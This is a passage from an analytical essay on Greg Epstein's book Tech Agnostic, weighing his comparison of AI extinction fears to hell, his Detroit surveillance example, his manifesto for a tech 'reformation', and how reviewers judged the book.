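Epstein likens hell to AI ending humanity. In the introduction, he writes that according to the effective altruism movement and many of its billionaire funders, AI poses "no less than a 10 percent risk" of killing every human being within the coming century. He cites a web page by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization in the movement. When he gave the same figure to Hendrix, he also mentioned *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

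Ord's figure for AI is indeed 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, but it is for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) also counts a collapse from which civilization never recovers and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord describes his numbers as rounded best guesses and says that none of them had moved far. 80,000 Hours used a similar definition. Its 2022 guess, given in Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, was "around 10%" for extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity. Hilton added that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%, and that the organization was open to either being right.

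Epstein should therefore have written "no more than" instead of "no less than." If all the outcomes together have a 10 percent chance, extinction alone has at most 10 percent, and less if collapse or dystopia is possible. The mistake doesn't matter much for his argument, since a 5 percent chance of extinction would frighten people too. But it makes him miss that living forever under a terrible regime is much more like hell than extinction is, since nobody suffers after extinction.

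Epstein told Hendrix that such predictions come from a small group that warns of a vast threat and says it can avert the danger, and perhaps that nobody else can. Fear then gives people a reason to follow the group wherever it leads and to pay for its work. Preachers have long used hell in this way. Meanwhile, Epstein argues, people neglect the harm that technology is already doing. His examples include data centers that he says use about 20% of the water in a district near Mexico City, where farmers are running short.

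Ord and Hilton don't claim to be the only ones who can help. Ord welcomed the new government institutes for AI safety and called for international treaties. Hilton thought that far too few people were working on the problem, about 300 worldwide. He estimated that the world spent around $50 million on it in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. With so little spending, the work can't have taken much money from other causes, though it may have taken more than its share of attention. 80,000 Hours has something to gain, though, because it recruits people for the careers it recommends.

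The argument fits AI companies better. Several of their founders have warned that AI could end humanity while asking investors for money to build it safely themselves, and their companies run the data centers. People who fear AI mostly want companies to build it more slowly, so the water that data centers use is a poor example of the harm done by belief in AI hell and has more to do with Altman's heaven.

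### Detroit

Epstein offers Detroit as a counter-example to distant doom because he thinks the apocalypse has already begun there. He spent two days in the city with Chris Gilliard, a privacy researcher known online for comparing tech leaders to comic book supervillains. Gilliard, who is very private, agreed to the visit only after Epstein arranged a joint interview with Gilliard's favorite comic book artist, Jim Starlin. Starlin created the villain Thanos, named after Thanatos, Freud's term for the death instinct, which Epstein also discusses.

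Epstein asked Gilliard about Project Green Light, a network of thousands of surveillance cameras that send live video from businesses to the police. In Epstein's account, the cameras let white suburbanites feel safe when they come into the city for shopping and sports, while nobody tries to improve life for the people who live there. Gilliard told him, "The tech apocalypse is already here, Greg. It's just unevenly distributed." He was adapting a line about the future usually credited to the science fiction writer William Gibson.

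The cameras at Detroit gas stations are better evidence than a forum post about a future god, because anyone can see them. But Gilliard and Ord mean different things by catastrophe. If Epstein is right about the cameras, they are a serious injustice to some of the city's residents, which the city could end by switching them off. Ord worries about disasters that nobody could ever undo. The cameras aren't evidence of how likely those disasters are, and a person can reasonably both oppose the cameras and fear the disasters.

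### What the likeness to religion proves

When Epstein told the Center for Humane Technology that the promise to transform all life was "profoundly religious", Daniel Barcay replied that this doesn't mean the people who make the promise are wrong. He thinks technologists talk about gods because they have no better words for new powers, and he worries that such talk hides the practical work of designing AI well. Whether a machine can escape human control depends on how it works and who is watching it, and a resemblance to the Book of Revelation doesn't make that more or less likely. Epstein partly accepts this, since he said in the same conversation that tech, unlike some religions he could name, has a "non-zero chance of actually causing an apocalypse". If so, he and Ord disagree about the size of the risk and how much attention it deserves, and the comparison with religion can't settle either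 question.

Effective altruists have their own answer to the charge. Helen Toner's 2014 essay *Effective Altruism Is a Question (not an ideology)* argues that the movement asks how to do the most good and doesn't prescribe the answer. That is a fair description of the aim, but a movement can ask an open question and still grow attached to one answer. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says the organization has warned of catastrophic risks from AI since 2016, and it still ranks the problems that AI raises as the most pressing in the world. A better defense is that effective altruists revise their predictions of catastrophe when the evidence changes, which preachers don't usually do with hell. In his 2024 talk, Ord lowered his assessment of climate risk because emissions and climate science had both moved away from the worst cases, and raised his assessment of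 nuclear risk because Russia had invaded Ukraine.

Epstein's own doubts were about what AI could do. He told Raskin and Barcay in November 2024 that a chatbot able to pass the Turing test was "pretty cool", but that there wasn't enough evidence that AI would transform everything. After Epstein left, Raskin said the conversation had been "a little too dismissive of the raw capabilities", and Barcay agreed. Raskin expected AI to change the world more than social media had.

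Two years later Raskin looks closer to the truth. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the leading laboratories' code. In December 2026 Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. Epstein asks people to withhold faith until there is evidence, and there is now much more evidence that AI is powerful than when he gave the interview, though none of it shows that Kurzweil is right about the end of death. In April 2026 Crary still said it was unclear why anyone should expect language models to become "agentic". She meant able to step back and ask what they ought to believe or do, which is a stricter test than finishing a long task alone.

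People inside the AI labs have also become more worried. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger's estimate is specifically about extinction and covers a much shorter period than the century in Epstein's introduction.

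Epstein's theory is that preachers of doom gain followers and money from it, but Coxon gave up a job, and the letter's signers were asking for limits on the work that pays them. The number of worried employees doesn't prove that the danger is real, since believers in a religion can also be numerous and sincere. The signers' view of what to do next is close to that of Epstein, who told Raskin and Barcay that he wanted more skepticism about technology and, in most cases, "a willingness to go slower".

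## The reform Epstein proposes and how reviewers judged the book

### Agnostic, not atheist

Epstein calls the outlook behind this wish tech agnosticism. He is an atheist about gods, but he writes in the introduction that he is "merely an agnostic" in the religion of technology, because surely some technologies are worth believing in. He told Hendrix that many of them are a higher power in the sense that they are stronger than he is, though not necessarily morally better. He doesn't know which of tech's prophecies will come true.

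While an ordinary agnostic doesn't know whether God exists, a tech agnostic doubts whether a product will do what its makers promise and whether people will be better off if it does. This is close to what the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley meant by "agnostic" when he coined the word in 1869. He wanted a rule against claiming certainty without evidence, and he applied it to every subject.

Many people use "agnostic" to mean someone who can't decide. Epstein told Publishers Weekly that he did too, until he met Lesley Hazleton, a journalist who finds joy in not knowing. In a Fast Company article that MIT News quotes, he says "it's honorable to admit not knowing an answer". He contrasts this with chatbots that confidently give bad advice, such as Google's suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

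Epstein wants people to judge claims about tech one at a time. He told the Center for Humane Technology that religious skepticism is thousands of years old in both India and Greece, and that some skeptics believed deeply in a god. People who love technology can likewise doubt a particular promise. He would respect someone who expected AI to do some things well but held off on accepting "Messianic savior claims". In the Hendrix interview, he asked religious listeners to treat tech with the doubt they already feel about other people's gods.

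When a Publishers Weekly interviewer brought up Jeff Bezos's $100 million pledge for AI solutions to climate change, Epstein cited Leah Stokes, a scholar of climate policy. She had told him that people already know how to get rid of 75% of emissions without any "AI magic bullet". Her point is a good reason to doubt anyone who says that the climate can't be saved without more data centers, though AI might still help with the other 25% or make the known methods cheaper.

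Epstein's agnostic rule of waiting for evidence works better for promises than for warnings. Someone can wait for evidence before investing in a miracle cure and lose little, but waiting for proof that a dam will break may be fatal. Epstein also doesn't say how much evidence is enough. His wish to go slower suggests that he accepts some caution before there is proof, but that is a separate principle that needs its own argument.

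### Why reform and not abolition

Epstein gives two main reasons for keeping tech. He compares writing a book against technology to writing one against humanity, since people have always made tools. He also admits that he doesn't know what could replace the tech religion if people destroyed it. The Boston Globe, as quoted on Penguin Random House's page for the book, describes him as "not even a tech minimalist". In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Epstein says he wants to bring digital things down from the heavens and put them "back into the toolbox".

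Epstein's models for the "Reformation" in his subtitle are milder than Martin Luther, whose protest split the Western church. In *Nautilus*, he names Martin Luther King Jr., who changed American Christianity; Rabbis for Human Rights, whose members work to protect the rights of Palestinians; and Lama Rod Owens, who was ordained in Tibetan Buddhism and wants to make it more inclusive. They all believed their communities could do good, were honest about the injustices, and tried to put them right, rather than leaving and calling those who stayed deluded.

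One weakness of the comparison is that these people could have left. A church loses money and influence when its members leave, so its leaders have some reason to listen to members. Epstein says in the introduction that nobody can realistically opt out of tech anymore. If he is right, tech's reformers can't threaten to leave and need another way to pressure companies.

### The reformers

Epstein told Hendrix that most of the people he found wisest about tech were women, people of color or both. He thinks people whom tech's hierarchies have marginalized can in some ways more easily see how to fight back. He named Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, and Kate O'Neill, a writer and consultant who calls herself the "Tech Humanist". Both told him about deeply painful experiences. He hoped readers would conclude that if these people could get past what tech had done to them and see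 it differently, they could too.

These stories may well encourage people, as Epstein says they encouraged him when he felt hopeless. They are less useful as a plan, because people harmed by a company may not know which rule or design would have prevented the harm, even though they often know more about it than the company does.

The most unusual proposal comes from Payton Croskey, then a recent Princeton graduate in African American studies and computer science. She called for an "augmented undercommons", a parallel place for everyone who refuses to submit to "technology's watchful eye", where they could also develop new ideas of freedom and security. The theorists Stefano Harney and Fred Moten popularized the word "undercommons" as a name for people who are inside an institution, such as a university, without accepting its terms.

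Epstein was impressed that Croskey, an undergraduate, could imagine a mythical or spiritual alternative to Silicon Valley, which he considers more of an idea than a place by now. She isn't planning a town or a website. Her vision reminds him of Bluesky, a social network where he can talk to people without an algorithm manipulating him. But Bluesky is a poor match because its posts are public and anyone can collect them, so it does little to protect people who don't want to be watched. It is also a company whose investors may one day want the growth that Epstein distrusts elsewhere.

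### The manifesto

The book ends with what Epstein calls a tech agnostic manifesto. Hendrix went through its main points in the interview:

- People should flatten tech's hierarchies, which first requires them to recognize these hierarchies as the product of a religious ideology and criticize them as such.
- They should think about the tech rituals in their own lives and how they want to relate to them.
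- They should pay attention to the tech apocalypse.
- They should honor "the apostates, heretics and Cassandras among us". Cassandra, in Greek myth, foretold disasters correctly and nobody believed her.
- Humanists, spiritual practitioners and others who are brave enough to build an alternative should shape the tech culture of the future.

Gralla also quotes the advice that readers should focus on what their "positive and compassionate ideals and values" require of them and should "Be a human in a tech-first world."

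Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares. Even if employees agreed that this arrangement rests on a quasi-religious belief in founders, he would still have the votes. To change that, someone would have to rewrite the company's charter or the rules for listing its shares, and seeing tech as a religion doesn't help much with either. Epstein's advice about rituals is easier to follow, because anyone can decide to look at a phone less often.

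### Are the remedies toothless?

Gralla accepts Epstein's account of how people treat tech but finds his solutions "bland, vague, and toothless." He compares them to the 1960s movement that brought guitars into Catholic masses. The music did nothing for women who wanted to become priests, and it didn't stop priests from raping children or the church from covering it up. Gralla argues that tech is a "hard-nosed business" that only strict regulation and tough prosecutors can restrain.

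Epstein agrees with more of this than Gralla suggests. He told Hendrix that tech needs real guardrails, real regulations and "real breaking up" of the biggest powers, and that getting there would be a struggle. In the Center for Humane Technology interview two weeks later, he said that "the real solutions are improving our human relationships". He didn't tell Hendrix which companies governments should break up, what the regulations should require or who should enforce them, and neither Hendrix nor Gralla reports any demand for regulation in the manifesto. Gralla is right that the remedies are vague, but wrong to imply that Epstein would leave tech companies to their own consciences.

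Gralla is also less convincing when he argues that tech needs prosecutors because it "isn't a religion". He himself complains that the Catholic Church protected abusive priests from prosecution, so religions need outside enforcement too. Someone can therefore accept Epstein's comparison and still want everything Gralla wants.

King would have been a good example of this for Epstein, because he both preached to churches and campaigned for laws. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. A tech reformation on King's model would have a legislative program. It would also need wide public support, because tech leaders have political power. Three days after the 2024 election, Epstein told Hendrix that people like Elon Musk were taking on the role that preachers such as Jerry Falwell had played for Ronald Reagan. If that is true, few politicians will regulate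 tech until voters admire its leaders less, and a book that makes people more skeptical could help. This is probably the best defense of Epstein's emphasis on culture, but it means the book only prepares for a reform that others would have to carry out.

Mike Goodwin, who reviewed the book favorably in The Presbyterian Outlook, saw the same problem but minded it less. He describes Epstein's humanism as one in which people shape practices and policies to address harm. He grants that the manifesto "may seem insufficient to some", but writes that Epstein may be a Luther for the twenty-first century if the alternative is resignation and indifference. The comparison is generous, because Luther's 95 theses attacked a particular practice that the pope could have stopped, the sale of indulgences, and none of the points Hendrix lists is that specific.

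### Reviewers on the comparison itself

The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (2024), a magazine that reviews books before publication, called *Tech Agnostic* "wide-ranging, provocative, and energetic" and welcomed its call to put screens aside and build real contact with people. But the reviewer found the book's case "not really persuasive", many of its connections tenuous, and some of its detours distracting.

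Penguin Random House's page for the book quotes only the praise from Kirkus. It also shortens Goodwin's sentence, keeping the line about Luther but cutting the concession about the manifesto and the condition about indifference. Publishers often do this, but anyone who knows the reviews only from that page will think they were more favorable than they were. The page also quotes The Economist, whose reviewer thought Epstein was "at his best" when he applied religious scholarship to tech.

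Kirkus gives no examples of tenuous connections, but Barbour makes a similar complaint in a longer review, *Technology will never be a god* (2025). He thinks the comparison with religion is useful for exploring the subject but becomes forced. In his view, Epstein starts drawing any link he can find, and the main argument gets lost among resemblances, some more credible than others. Epstein's reading of Sam Altman's tweet about abundance is a fair example of a weak one. Barbour, who teaches at Western Sydney University, also disputes that tech is the first kind of capitalism to present itself as a moral project, since defenders of commerce were already presenting it that way in the eighteenth century.

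Barbour also criticizes Epstein's choice of interviewees. Much of the book consists of interviews with elites in industry and universities. Epstein has remarkable access to them, probably because of Harvard and MIT. Yet halfway through, he asks how many traumatized content moderators in Manila, lithium miners in the Congo and Chinese factory workers there are for every person who enjoys the benefits. He then calls for close character studies of the people tech treats as "extras". Barbour thinks Epstein should have put these questions to himself.

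This criticism is partly unfair, because Epstein did interview gig workers and labor activists. But the reformers he singles out in interviews and essays include a law professor, a consultant and a Princeton graduate, and Barbour is right that such people supply most of the ideas. That may also help explain why the manifesto is so general, since a content moderator in Manila would probably ask first for better pay and psychological care.

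Graeff gave the book three stars out of five in *Tech Agnostic book review* (August 2025). He studies technology as culture, and he credits Epstein with noticing the importance of faith, which scholars like himself often miss. He writes that people with irrational hopes for technology are not simply the victims of hucksters, because systems of values can outlive the people who started them. The book's conclusion persuaded him that agnosticism is a noble position and a choice "rather than a cop out", and he now counts himself a tech agnostic.

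Graeff complains that he learned nothing new about tech's ethical problems and that an essay could have made the main argument. He enjoyed the stories, but he already knew some of the events and is friends with some of the people Epstein interviewed. Someone who had never heard of Chris Gilliard or Detroit's cameras would get more from the book. Still, Epstein's *Nautilus* essay makes the main argument in three short parts and loses little of it. This suggests that Graeff is right that an essay was enough for the argument, and that the stories are the reason to read the book.

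### What the reviewers left out

Kirkus, Gralla, Graeff, Goodwin and Barbour do not discuss effective altruism or the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Barbour comes closest, with a few paragraphs on Levandowski, Kurzweil and the hope that a chosen few will upload themselves into paradise. As a result, none of the five noticed that Epstein had misread Bostrom or reversed the 10 percent figure, and none tested his claim that fear of AI works like fear of hell. Raskin and Barcay did press him on what AI can do, but in an interview rather than a review.

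Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies to Torres, who made a charge much like Epstein's. Torres describes TESCREAL as a new secular religion that atheists invented because their lives lacked the meaning and hope that religion used to provide. The article argues that the supposed religion has no common creed, since an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. It adds that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that doing so isn't sinister.

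The second answer is even stronger against Epstein than against Torres, because Epstein's first book recommended this kind of hope to nonreligious people. He can hardly object when effective altruists find meaning in trying to save the world, though he can still object to promises without evidence and to the neglect of people who are suffering now. The *Humanist Manifesto* isn't a clear example of a secular alternative to religion, because its signers called their humanism religious.

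### Awards and later work

Porchlight, a bookseller that gives annual awards for business books, named Tech Agnostic the 2024 Book of the Year in the category "Big Ideas & New Perspectives". The book also won an Artificiality Book Award that year, according to the description of a March 2025 podcast interview with Epstein. The Boston Globe and The Observer, The Guardian's Sunday sister paper, both covered it around publication. The passages that Penguin Random House quotes from them explain Epstein's argument without evaluating it. Academic attention came later, with an eight-page review by Phillip Ashby that Virginia Tech published in May 2026.

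Epstein has since tried to take the argument to religious communities. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he began a series of dialogues in fall 2025 with influential religious, spiritual and ethical leaders about Silicon Valley's role in people's lives. The project's premise is that people can make useful technology without making it an object of worship or a "would-be-God", and that this is a moral issue. This is consistent with his comment to Publishers Weekly that he would rather see Silicon Valley's emerging leaders talk with people who sincerely preach God as love than turn to a gospel of optimization.

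The Omidyar Network supports the dialogues. Pierre Omidyar, who founded it with his wife Pam, made his fortune by founding eBay, so money from tech is helping to pay for tech's reformation. This fits Epstein's preference for change from within, but it also gives him a reason to name the companies he wants governments to break up, since people may otherwise suspect him of sparing his funders. Religious communities are also sensible partners because they already have members, meeting places and experience of political campaigns, which a manifesto lacks.

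Epstein is also planning a series of graphic novels about work, technology and religion. He will look for ways to bring together academics, journalists and popular culture to encourage critical thinking and interfaith dialogue about AI, according to *Greg M. Epstein*, a page from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics.
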